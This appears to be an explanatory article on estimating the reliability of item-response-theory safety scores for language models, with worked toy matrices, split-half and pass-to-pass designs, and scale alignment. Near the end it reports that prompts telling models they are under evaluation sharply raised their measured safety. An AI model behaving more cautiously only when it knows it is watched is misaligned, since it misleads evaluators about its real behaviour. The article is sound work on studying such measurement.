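# Checking the stability of item-response-theory safety scores: split-half and pass-to-pass reliability

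## What is being estimated, and what it means for an estimate to be reliable

Split-half and pass-to-pass checks test whether language models' safety scores, estimated with item response theory (IRT), would stay about the same on a repeat measurement. IRT is a class of statistical models from educational testing that explain each answer on a test by the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. In AI safety, the test is a benchmark, which consists of prompts, many of them harmful requests, and a rule for judging each response safe or unsafe. The language model is the test-taker, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. Fitting an IRT model to the results estimates how safe each language model is and how hard each prompt is to handle safely.

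These estimates depend on a limited set of prompts and language models, and often on a single generated answer per prompt, so they would change if any of those changed. A split-half check measures how much they change by fitting the IRT model separately to two disjoint parts of the data and comparing the results. A pass-to-pass check compares fits to separate passes, which are complete runs of the benchmark in which every language model answers every prompt again.

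### The response matrix

An IRT analysis begins with a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, presents this response matrix as the common format behind every AI evaluation. In red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output, the rows are models, the columns are attack prompts and each cell is safe (1) or unsafe (0). An item includes the scoring rule as well as the prompt, because a stricter rule applied to the same answers would produce different values in the column.

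The rows also need careful definition, because one language model behaves differently at different sampling settings, especially temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most probable next word. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, therefore treated each combination of a model and its settings as a separate test-taker, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. A safety estimate obtained this way applies to that combination, and the same model deployed at another temperature counts as a different test-taker.

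Here is a made-up matrix with four configurations and five items:

| Configuration | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The last column is the raw safe-response rate, the share of items that a configuration handled safely. Safety papers more often report its complement, the jailbreak success rate or attack success rate. The raw rate is easy to compute and explain, but it doesn't show which items a configuration handled safely. B and C tie at 0.6, although B was safe on the three easiest items, while C failed item 3 but was safe on item 5, which even A failed. The rate also depends on the mix of items. Without item 1, B and C would fall to 0.5 and D to zero, even though their behavior would be the same.

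All four configurations handled item 1 safely, so it gives no information about how they differ. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, removed such items and unanswered ones before fitting, reducing their eight benchmarks from 5,255 items to 5,067. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, went a little further and dropped every item whose response variance across models was 0.01 or less, meaning that about 99% or more of the models agreed on it.

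### The two-parameter logistic model

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives the probability of a safe response from one number for the configuration and two for the item:

P(safe) = σ(α(θ − β)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The configuration has an ability, θ, and the item has a difficulty, β, and a discrimination, α. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5.

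If a configuration has θ = 1.0 and an item has β = 0.2 and α = 1.5, then α(θ − β) = 1.2, and the probability of a safe response is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. A less safe configuration with θ = −0.6 is as far below the item's difficulty as the first is above it, so its probability is 0.23. If α were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.40. The gap between the configurations would shrink from 54 percentage points to 20, so a response to the item with lower α is much weaker evidence about which configuration is safer.

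Notation varies between papers. Both Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues write a for discrimination and b for difficulty, while Zhang and colleagues write α and β. Cronbach's α is a reliability coefficient for whole tests, not a discrimination parameter.

Setting α to 1 for every item gives the one-parameter, or Rasch, model, which does not seem to fit safety data well. In the fits by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of the eight benchmarks, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. Zhang and colleagues also preferred the 2PL, based on two standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters.

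The choice between the Rasch model and the 2PL can change a ranking. Under the Rasch model, the number of safe responses contains all the information in the responses about θ, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* derives, so B and C in the table must receive the same ability estimate. Under the 2PL, the count is weighted, and each safe response adds its item's α. (In the log-likelihood, the only term that involves both θ and the responses is θ times the sum of α over the safely handled items.) B and C were both safe on items 1 and 2, but B was also safe on item 3 and C on item 5. B therefore ranks above C exactly when item 3 has the higher α. Item 5 is harder, but that does not affect the ranking. Because the α values are the weights, an error in α passes directly into the estimate of θ.

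### What the parameters mean for language models

The term "ability" comes from educational testing and fits safety awkwardly. Zhang and colleagues use "safety robustness" instead, while Spagliardi and colleagues use "latent safety ability" and distinguish it from the "safety score", their name for the raw rate. θ is a configuration's position relative to the others in the fit. Its origin and unit are set by convention, usually a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so θ = 1 does not mean "safe" in any absolute sense.

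The scoring rule determines what θ measures. On benchmarks of harmful requests, a 1 generally means the model refused. On OR-Bench-Hard, which contains benign requests that look harmful, a 1 means it answered. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated abilities on each benchmark separately, those on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with those on two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A model that refused everything would rank highest on the refusal benchmarks and lowest on OR-Bench-Hard. The biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to bioweapons, scores correct answers as unsafe, so a model that knows no biology would appear very safe.

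An item's difficulty, β, measures how hard it is to respond to the item safely. It is the ability at which a safe response is as likely as an unsafe one, so it lies on the same scale as θ. A blunt request that nearly every model refuses has a low β, while a jailbreak that works on all but the most robust configurations has a high β.

Discrimination, α, sets how steep the curve is at θ = β, where the probability of a safe response rises by α/4 per unit of ability. An item can have a low α because its prompt is mostly harmless. For example, one prompt in MultiJail, the multilingual jailbreak benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing it has little to do with robustness, so we would expect the item to separate safe from unsafe configurations poorly. An automated rating put 45 of the benchmark's 315 distinct prompts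 in the benign or mostly harmless range. For their multilingual data, Zhang and colleagues also add language terms inside the bracket (γ, δ and the cross-lingual gap τ), but the core of the formula stays the same.

Nobody observes θ, α or β directly. Fitting software estimates them by looking for the values that make the response matrix most probable, usually with a prior, a starting assumption that pulls extreme values towards more typical ones. Each estimate has an error, which is larger for some estimates than for others. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models had raw rates above 0.95, and IRT spread those 67 over a range of θ from 1.19 to 6.06. On 1,000 items, a rate of 0.999 means one unsafe answer, and a second would lower the log-odds of the rate by 0.69. At a rate of 0.957, one more unsafe answer lowers the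 log-odds by about 0.02. θ is a different quantity from these log-odds, but it stretches the top of the scale in much the same way. Wide gaps among the safest models may therefore depend on a few answers, and we can't tell from the fit alone whether the same gaps would appear a second time.

### Reliability

Classical test theory, the older framework of educational measurement, supplies the definition. It splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

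X = T + E

The true score is the average that a test-taker would obtain over endless independent repetitions of the measurement. Errors average zero and have no correlation with true scores, so across a pool of test-takers the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the true share of the total:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

If true scores in a pool have a variance of 0.8 and errors have a variance of 0.2, reliability is 0.8. A reliability of 1 means there is no error, and a reliability of 0 means the differences between observed scores are entirely error.

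True scores can't be observed, so no one can compute this ratio from its definition, but two parallel measurements make it possible to estimate it. Suppose each test-taker has scores X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, with the same true score in both, errors of equal variance, and no correlation between the two errors. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the sum of the covariances of T with itself, of T with each error, and of the errors with each other. All of these are zero except the first, which is Var(T). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Because the two variances are equal, that product is Var(X), so the correlation is Var(T) / Var(X), which is the reliability.

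The derivation also shows when a correlation misleads. If both measurements reuse the same generated answers, a lucky refusal counts in both, so their errors correlate and the coefficient overstates reliability. The correlation also does not detect a constant shift between measurements, because adding 0.3 to every score in the second changes neither the covariance nor the variances.

This carries over to IRT mostly by substitution. An estimated ability is the true θ plus an estimation error, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* shows that the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true abilities plus the average squared standard error. A prior complicates this because it shrinks estimates towards the mean, which reduces their variance, but shrinkage by one common factor does not change a correlation.

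The same argument applies to items. The reliability of β is the share of variance in the estimated difficulties that reflects real differences between items, and α has its own reliability. The reliabilities of θ, β and α can differ a great deal within one fit. In the MultiJail data, each pass provides 3,150 responses for estimating a configuration's θ, while each prompt in each language has responses from only 61 configurations.

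Reliability also depends on which configurations are in the pool. If the errors in θ have a variance of 0.04, reliability is 0.96 among configurations whose true abilities have a variance of 1, but only 0.71 among more similar configurations whose true abilities have a variance of 0.1.

Reliability concerns whether a procedure would give the same result again, and validity concerns whether the evidence supports interpreting that result as a measure of safety. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable, and a benchmark can give each model the same score on every run while measuring something other than safety.

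### Three sources of error

Repeating a measurement can reveal error only from the things that change between repetitions. For an IRT fit to a safety benchmark, a researcher can vary the items, the model configurations used to calibrate them, or the answers those configurations happened to generate.

A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger domain of prompts that its makers could equally have written. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the resulting error data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, the variation among one model's answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance. Separating them matters because two configurations can have the same total variance but behave differently when a test is repeated. Suppose two configurations both have a long-run safe rate of 0.9. The erratic one is safe with probability 0.9 on every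 item, while the consistent one always handles 90% of items safely and always fails on the other 10%. For both, a single response to a randomly drawn item has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the safe rate on 400 items has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Rerunning the same 400 items shifts the erratic configuration's rate by about that much and leaves the consistent one's unchanged, whereas drawing 400 new items shifts both.

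The choice of model configurations matters because each item's α and β are estimated from one column of the matrix, which has only one entry per configuration. Tests for people often have thousands of test-takers, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192 language models and found that plain maximum-likelihood fits are usually unstable at that scale. In the toy matrix, for example, if the true order of ability is A, B, C, D, then item 3 divides the four configurations perfectly. A steeper curve always fits item 3 better, so its α grows without limit. Adding one configuration that breaks the pattern makes α finite.

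To see how much this matters in practice, they divided their models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination the items kept in the other. Averaged over ten random splits, the items kept 28% on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors on the item parameters, these figures rose to 68% and 76%. Some of the loss comes from the selection itself, since the top 25 items in any noisy ranking are there partly by chance.

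*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a similar test on school mathematics problems in eleven languages, with a pool of 102 language models split into halves of 51. The discriminations (α) from the two halves had a mean rank correlation of 0.614, ranging from 0.424 to 0.754. The paper calls this agreement strong. It rules out α being pure noise at this pool size, but picking individual items by α would give a rather different list from each half.

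The answers can change even when the items and configurations are fixed, because a language model at a temperature above zero samples its words at random. On a borderline prompt, it may refuse on one run and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) isolates this variation by testing four open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature, for 70,080 responses in all. Runs that differ only in their seed are passes of one configuration. Changing the temperature changes the configuration, so only the differences between seeds count as error in the answers.

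Greedy decoding, the usual meaning of temperature zero, takes the most probable token at every step. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the resulting single output hides the variation that sampling would reveal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and item at temperature zero. The model endpoints they queried still did not reproduce their own responses exactly, and they had to collect some responses again to measure this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues instead sampled ten responses per prompt from every configuration.

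Stanford AIMS Lab lists prompt wording and disagreement among judges as two further sources of variability. Splitting items or models changes neither, and nor does running more passes, unless a language model does the judging and its verdicts vary from run to run. In that case, pass-to-pass differences combine noise in the answers with noise in the judging. If the judge consistently makes the same mistake, such as marking politely worded but harmful answers as safe, the mistake recurs in every half and on every pass and becomes part of the true score.

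## Choosing what to split: items, models or passes

To test for one of these sources of error, a researcher has to split the data along the dimension where the error arises. If a researcher splits a benchmark's items into two halves and fits the IRT model to each half, every model configuration gets two ability estimates, but each item gets only one difficulty estimate because it is in only one half. Comparing difficulties, discriminations or cross-lingual gaps (τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language) requires the same items in both fits, so the researcher has to split the configurations or the passes instead.

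| Unit split | Parameters with two estimates | Source of error tested | What both halves share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | θ | Choice of items, plus randomness in the answers | Configurations, scoring rule, judge |
| Model configurations | β, α, τ | Choice of configurations, plus randomness in the answers | Items and their wording, scoring rule, judge |
| Passes | θ, β, α, τ | Randomness in the answers, and in the judge's verdicts if they vary | Items, configurations, scoring rule, the judge's consistent mistakes |

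Randomness in the answers affects every row because the two halves never share a generated answer. A difference in θ between two item halves could therefore come from the items or from luck in sampling. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that with only one answer per configuration and item, no analysis can separate a configuration's particular weakness on an item from an unlucky draw.

With several passes, a researcher can separate the effect of item choice from variation between passes by splitting the answers both by item and by pass. Ten passes of a 3,150-item benchmark give each configuration 31,500 answers, so half the items over all ten passes and all the items over five passes both come to 15,750. If θ agrees less well between the item halves than between the pass halves, the choice of items accounts for the difference.

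A pass split is the only option for a quantity defined for one model on one item. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), for example, measures how much irrelevant text in the prompt changes a model's performance on each question, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. Randomly splitting the trials into two groups gives two sets of per-question changes for each model. The two sets correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and at 0.50 on HLE, a set of very hard questions.

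A pass split gives two estimates of everything, but it isn't enough on its own because it can't show what would happen with other items or other models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports both an item split and a comparison between runs for a questionnaire given to language models. Scores from odd- and even-numbered items agreed at 0.927 to 0.995, depending on the scale, after a correction for halving the test. Scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or more. According to the paper, the figure for runs describes how consistently the same 25 models generate answers, and whether the questionnaire's structure would hold for new models is a separate question.

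Testing whether item parameters hold for new models requires a split by configuration. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* finds that an item's discrimination in one language hardly predicts its discrimination in another, with a mean rank correlation of about 0.10. Either translation changes the discriminations, or the estimates are too noisy to match. Within each language, the estimates from the two halves of the paper's model pool, described earlier, agreed strongly, so noise explains only part of the mismatch.

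Any split also leaves each fit with less data, which matters most when the test-takers barely differ. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) ranks language models that act as judges by an angle computed from their scores, and compares the rankings over 200 random item halves. The rankings correlated at 0.96 for task quality, 0.97 for linguistic acceptability and 0.74 for hallucinations. On another dataset, with 40 judges and 405 items, the correlation was about zero, although a judge's angle changed by only 2.2 degrees between halves, slightly less than on the other tasks. The judges' angles had a standard deviation of only 1.6 degrees, so even this small change was enough to change their order. We should expect similarly unstable rankings on safety benchmarks where most models refuse nearly everything.

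### Why one split is not enough

A small made-up example shows how much can depend on which items land in which half. Four configurations answer six unrelated prompts, which alternate between English and Swahili:

| Configuration | 1 (English) | 2 (Swahili) | 3 (English) | 4 (Swahili) | 5 (English) | 6 (Swahili) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
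| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We use counts of safe responses here instead of fitted abilities because they are enough to show the problem. In an odd-even split, A to D have 3, 3, 1 and 0 safe responses in one half and 3, 0, 2 and 1 in the other. The correlation between the halves is only 0.09, which makes the benchmark look useless. If we instead put the first three items in one half and the last three in the other, the counts are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 1, 0, and the benchmark looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.97.

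There are ten ways to divide six items into two halves of three. Two give 0.97, six give 0.66 or 0.67, and the other two give 0.19 and 0.09. The average is 0.62, but the result of a single split depends heavily on which items are in each half.

The odd-even split gave such a low correlation because it put all the English prompts in one half and all the Swahili prompts in the other. The correlation reflects a real difference in B's behavior, since B is safe only in English, but it is a poor guide to how B would score on a new benchmark with the same mix of languages. Benchmark files often have this kind of regular order. If each prompt is followed by its paraphrase, an odd-even split separates originals from paraphrases. If the file is sorted by type of harm, splitting it in the middle produces halves that cover different harms.

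The same thing happens with real data. Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability*, compared ways of splitting data from four psychological tasks. One of these, the Implicit Association Task, alternates two kinds of trial, so an odd-even split puts each kind in its own half. That split gave a reliability of 0.76, while an odd-even split that balanced the conditions and kinds of trial gave 0.89. Over 10,000 random splits, the average reliability was 0.82, and 95% of the values fell between 0.73 and 0.90.

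The remedy is to split at random many times, then report the average coefficient and its spread. For raw safe-response rates, Cronbach's α averages over all possible splits in one formula. IRT estimates have no such shortcut, so every split needs two new fits.

Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, simulated how many splits are needed for 95% of averages to fall within 0.01 of the average over 20,000 splits. In every condition they tried, 5,400 were enough. With IRT, that would mean 10,800 fits, two per split. Fewer splits are often enough, because the standard error of the average is roughly the standard deviation across splits divided by the square root of the number of splits. In three of the four tasks that Pronk and colleagues studied, that standard deviation was at most about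 0.05. At 0.05, ten splits give a standard error of 0.016 and a hundred give 0.005. More splits make the average more precise only for the items and models already in the data.

The two halves of each split must not overlap. Pronk and colleagues recommended a method that draws two full-length samples with replacement, so no correction for test length is needed. About 40% of the items would appear in both samples, with the same lucky or unlucky answers. In simulations, Kahveci and colleagues found that this method strongly overestimated reliability.

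### Balancing the halves and keeping near-copies together

Random halves can still be unbalanced. Stratified splitting prevents this by dividing the items within each harm category or language separately, so that both halves get about the same share of each. In the simulations by Kahveci and colleagues, stratified random splits gave the most accurate reliability estimates.

Stratifying by harm category probably adds little for a large safety benchmark that already uses many random splits. On MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues found that safe-response rates ranged from 0.865 for child abuse to 0.978 for requests for personal information. Configurations agreed only moderately on which categories were hardest, so an unbalanced split could change how the configurations rank. But once the IRT model had accounted for ability and difficulty, the residuals for two items in the same category correlated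 at only 0.027 on average, against 0.004 for items in different categories. Stratifying takes almost no extra work, though, and it matters more for small benchmarks and single splits.

Near-copies, by contrast, need to stay in the same half. MultiJail has 315 prompts, each in ten languages. If a researcher splits the 3,150 items at random, the chance that all ten versions of a prompt land in the same half is about 1 in 500, so almost every prompt will have versions in both. Suppose a configuration fails a prompt about hot-wiring cars in most languages. Those failures lower its θ in both halves and look like a stable lack of safety, even though a benchmark without that prompt would have given a higher estimate. The split-half coefficient therefore overstates how well θ would hold up on new prompts.

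Translations are not exact copies. On translated mathematics problems, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports rank correlations between item difficulties ranging from 0.190 for French and Telugu to 0.718 for German and Russian. Blind spots may carry over between languages just as unevenly. It is still safer to keep all versions of a prompt in one half, including paraphrases of the same request. On MultiJail, this automatically balances the languages because every prompt exists in all ten.

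Whether to spread a group over both halves or keep it together depends on what a new version of the benchmark would look like. It would probably cover the same harm categories and languages, so both halves should contain them. It would have different prompts, so each prompt should stay in one half with its near-copies. Kahveci and colleagues wanted to predict the result of repeating a task with the same stimuli, so they instead recommend giving both halves equal numbers of trials for each stimulus. For a safety benchmark, a pass split is the way to make that prediction.

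Some configurations are also near-copies of each other. The 61 configurations in the study by Zhang and colleagues are 16 base models at up to four sampling settings each. Two configurations of the same base model differed in θ by 0.044 on average. Configurations of different base models differed by 0.465, even though the comparison included only pairs whose jailbreak success rates were within one percentage point. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the IRT model with one configuration per base model, the ranking by θ hardly changed (rank correlation 0.993).

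If a researcher splits the 61 configurations individually, a base model with four configurations has about an 11% chance of landing entirely in one half. Both halves then contain nearly the same base models, so their difficulty estimates will agree better than estimates from two separate groups of models would. Splitting by base model avoids this overlap but leaves only eight base models in each half. The coefficient for β will probably be lower, but it is the relevant one for anyone who wants to reuse the difficulties with new models.

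With so few base models, it also helps to stratify the split by developer. Four of the 16 are Grok models, and all their configurations were least safe in English. A random split puts all four in the same half about 8% of the time, and cross-lingual gaps would then be estimated from quite different sets of models in each half. Putting two in each half prevents this. To test a claim about models from developers outside the sample, however, each developer's models should stay together, and five developers are too few for a convincing test.

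### Splitting both ways: a study of language models as graders

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, split both the items and the test-takers of the same response matrix. The study concerns grading, but its design would work equally well for a safety benchmark. The test-takers were 17 open-weight language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. Each model assigned one of five labels, such as "contradictory" or "irrelevant", to students' short answers to science questions from two benchmarks, SciEntsBank and Beetle. Each student answer is an item, and a 1 in the matrix means the model's label matched the experts' label.

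Many student answers respond to the same question, and a model may be unusually good at grading some questions. The IRT model therefore has an extra term:

P(correct label) = σ(θ − b + u)

Here θ is the model's grading ability, b is the difficulty of grading the student answer, and u is the model's deviation on the question being answered. The researchers left out a discrimination parameter because they did not want to estimate one for each of so many student answers.

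To test θ, Cong and colleagues randomly divided the student answers to each question into two halves and fitted all 17 models on each half. To test b, they randomly divided the models into two groups and fitted each group on all the student answers. They repeated both procedures ten times, put each pair of estimates on a common scale and averaged the results:

| Benchmark | Parameter | Unit split | Correlation | Root-mean-square difference | Mean absolute difference |
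|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank | Ability (θ) | Student answers | 0.996 | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| SciEntsBank | Difficulty (b) | Models | 0.791 | 0.595 | 0.461 |
| Beetle | Ability (θ) | Student answers | 0.994 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Beetle | Difficulty (b) | Models | 0.786 | 0.595 | 0.464 |

All the fits converged, but the difficulty estimates were much less stable than the ability estimates. Cong and colleagues think this is because they are based on far less data. Within each half, a model's ability estimate uses about half of the benchmark's student answers, while a student answer's difficulty estimate uses only eight or nine models. Safety benchmarks also usually have many more items than models, so a high reliability coefficient for ability (θ) is little evidence that difficulty (β) is stable.

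The 0.996 coefficient for ability also shows only that the abilities would be stable with new student answers to the same questions, because both halves contained the same questions. A model that happens to be good at grading these particular questions can get a higher θ in both halves, although the u term should absorb some of the effect. To test whether the abilities would be stable with new questions, the researchers would have had to keep all the student answers to each question in the same half.

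The agreement of 0.79 on difficulty may be somewhat too high, because the random split of models ignored model families. Sixteen of the 17 models belong to five families of three or four. On Beetle, the three Ministral models had almost identical abilities (−0.645, −0.649 and −0.645). Similar abilities don't prove that the models mislabel the same student answers, but if related models do tend to make the same mistakes, two groups of unrelated models would agree less.

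Cong and colleagues also simulated new data from the fitted model, refitted the model to those data and compared the estimates with the original values. The correlations were 0.999 and 0.998 for ability and about 0.90 for difficulty. Simulated data follow the IRT model exactly, so these results show only how well the fitting procedure works when the model is true. The split halves use real grades, which may not follow the model.

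Neither split required new output from the language models, so a safety researcher with a single pass could run both. But a single pass can't show how much the results would change on a rerun, and in this study all the models ran at temperature zero, which hides most of that variation anyway.

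## Refitting each part and putting the estimates on one scale

Once the data are in two parts, the researcher fits the IRT model to each part separately, using nothing from the other fit, including its abilities, item parameters and starting values. Both fits use the same model, priors, software and settings, because a difference in any of these could change the estimates even if the data in the two parts agreed.

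Fitting all the data once and then estimating θ from each half of the items, with α and β fixed, gives two sets of abilities that are not independent. In the full fit, each item's α and β depend on the estimated abilities, which depend on the answers to every item, including those in the other half.

Overlapping data cause a similar problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates item difficulties from 12 language models, then leaves out one model at a time and compares each refit with the full fit. The paper takes the consistently high correlations as evidence that 12 models are enough. But each refit shares 11 models with the full fit. If an item's difficulty were just the average of 12 random numbers, one per model, the average of all 12 would still correlate with the average of 11 of them at √(11/12), or 0.96, so pure noise would pass this test. Leaving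 out one model can show whether an unusual model distorts the difficulties, but not whether a different set of models would give similar ones.

Splitting the configurations can also make an item's difficulty impossible to estimate from the data in one half. If two of 60 configurations fail an item, both land in the same half in 49% of random splits, and the other half has only safe answers to that item. The researcher should decide beforehand whether to drop such items from both halves or use the prior for the missing difficulty, and should report how many there were. On a benchmark where most models refuse nearly everything, dropping them can remove many items, and the coefficient then applies only to the rest.

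Two fits can also differ because the software stopped at a poor solution in one of them. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that the 2PL multiplies unknown abilities by unknown discriminations, so a fit can converge without finding the best solution. Running each fit from several random starting points and keeping the best result reduces this risk.

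### Why the scale has no fixed origin or unit

The 2PL uses only the product α(θ − β), and many sets of parameters give the same product. We can subtract any number m from every ability and difficulty, divide the results by any positive number s, and multiply every discrimination by s:

θ′ = (θ − m)/s, β′ = (β − m)/s, α′ = sα

Then α′(θ′ − β′) = α(θ − β), so every probability stays the same. In the earlier example, θ = 1.0, β = 0.2 and α = 1.5 gave a product of 1.2. With m = 0.5 and s = 2, the parameters become θ′ = 0.25, β′ = −0.15 and α′ = 3. The product is 3 × 0.40, which is still 1.2.

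These versions fit any data equally well, so the software needs two constraints, one for the origin and one for the unit. Usually, the mean of ability is set to zero and its standard deviation to one, although constraints on the items work too. The Rasch model needs only a constraint on the origin, because setting α to 1 already fixes the unit.

These constraints matter most when a researcher splits the configurations, because each half has its own mean ability and spread. Those differences change the item estimates even if the items behave the same way in both halves. If the configurations in half A are safer by 0.3 on average, every item looks 0.3 easier in half A than in half B. If the true abilities have a standard deviation of 1.2 in half A and 0.8 in half B, every estimated α is 50% higher in half A.

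Splitting items or passes causes less trouble because the same configurations appear in both fits. The two scales can still differ slightly, since a prior pulls noisy estimates closer together than precise ones.

### Aligning two fits by mean and standard deviation

The simplest remedy is to rescale the estimates from half B so that they have the same mean and standard deviation as those from half A. If M is the mean of the estimates in a half and S is their standard deviation, each difficulty from half B becomes:

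β* = M_A + (S_A / S_B)(β_B − M_B)

Here are made-up difficulties for five items:

| Item | Half A | Half B, as fitted | Half B, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The ratio of the standard deviations is 2, so the researcher subtracts 0.5 from each difficulty in half B and doubles the result. To keep the probabilities unchanged, the researcher also transforms the abilities from half B in the same way and divides each α from half B by 2.

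Before alignment, the two sets of difficulties differ by 0.70 on average, mostly because their scales are arbitrary. After alignment, the mean absolute difference is 0.40, all of it from items 2 and 3, whose order differs between the halves. The Pearson correlation is 0.90 before and after, because adding a constant to all the values or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it.

Alignment is sensitive to extreme estimates. If item 5 had a difficulty of 10 in half B, the mean there would rise to 2.2 and the standard deviation to 3.9. After alignment, the difficulties of the other four items would range from −0.97 to −0.43, compared with −2 to 1 in half A. One extreme estimate would therefore make the two halves appear to disagree on every other item. The researcher should look for such estimates before aligning, and set any rule for excluding them before seeing the coefficient.

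### How a uniform shift in safety disappears

Correlation ignores a constant shift between two sets of estimates. This is harmless when the shift is arbitrary, but sometimes the shift reflects a real change in behavior. If four configurations have abilities of −0.9, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 on one pass, and all four are 0.5 lower on the next, the correlation between passes is exactly 1, while the mean absolute difference is 0.5.

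Even the absolute difference shows the change only if both passes are on the same fixed scale. If each fit sets the mean ability to zero, the abilities come out identical and every item's difficulty rises by 0.5, as if the prompts had become harder. Aligning the difficulties then removes that sign of the change too. Cong and colleagues aligned their estimates by mean and standard deviation before comparing them, so the small average differences they found do not include any overall shift between halves. That was reasonable for their purpose, since their halves came from a single run and the models had not changed.

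To detect a uniform shift, the researcher can estimate abilities on one pass with the item parameters fixed at their values from the other, or align the two fits on anchor prompts assumed to be equally difficult in both. Fixing the parameters breaks the rule against carrying anything over, so that analysis can supplement the reliability check but not replace it. A simpler option is to compare the two passes' average raw safe-response rates.

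Fonseca Rivera and colleagues produced large shifts in estimated ability with system prompts telling models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every item of a HarmBench subset, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is about 1. The largest increase was 3.94. Instructions that covered only a model's weakest harm category, or only prompts with a trigger phrase, changed it by only 0.24 to 0.35. They could measure these changes because they kept the item parameters fixed. If every configuration in a pool had shifted by 1.69 between two separately fitted passes, the correlation between the passes would not have revealed the shift.

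A change in scoring can have a similar effect. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 language models that appeared on two leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With the item parameters fixed, records from one leaderboard tended to give higher abilities. That leaderboard recorded whether each answer was correct, while the other recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The gap in accuracy became much smaller when Takayama and Shimizu took each model's most probable option as its answer. In a safety study, switching to a stricter judge between passes could similarly lower every ability.

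### How fits fail with few models and many items

Some estimates have no finite value. One example is the α of item 3 in the first example matrix, an item that A and B handled safely and C and D failed. If A, B, C and D have abilities of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 and the item has β = 0, the probability of all four results rises with α, from 0.21 at α = 1 to 0.84 at α = 5 and 0.9999 at α = 20.

Splitting the configurations makes it more common for an item's α to diverge. If only one configuration breaks the pattern in the full data, it ends up in one half, and α diverges in the other.

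An item's difficulty estimate, β, diverges when every configuration gives the same result on that item. If all the results are safe, the fit keeps improving as β falls, and if all are unsafe, it keeps improving as β rises. One exception in a large pool makes β finite but leaves it very imprecise.

Difficulty also becomes unstable when α is close to zero, because an item with a nearly flat curve reaches a probability of 0.5 only far from the data, if at all. Suppose the log-odds of a safe response are 0.2 at average ability. Then β = −0.2/α, which is −0.4 for α = 0.5 but −20 for α = 0.01. When α is that small, a tiny change in it moves β by several units. Adding more models does not always solve this problem. Takayama and Shimizu had about 6,500 models for MMLU, yet 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had an estimated α of exactly zero.

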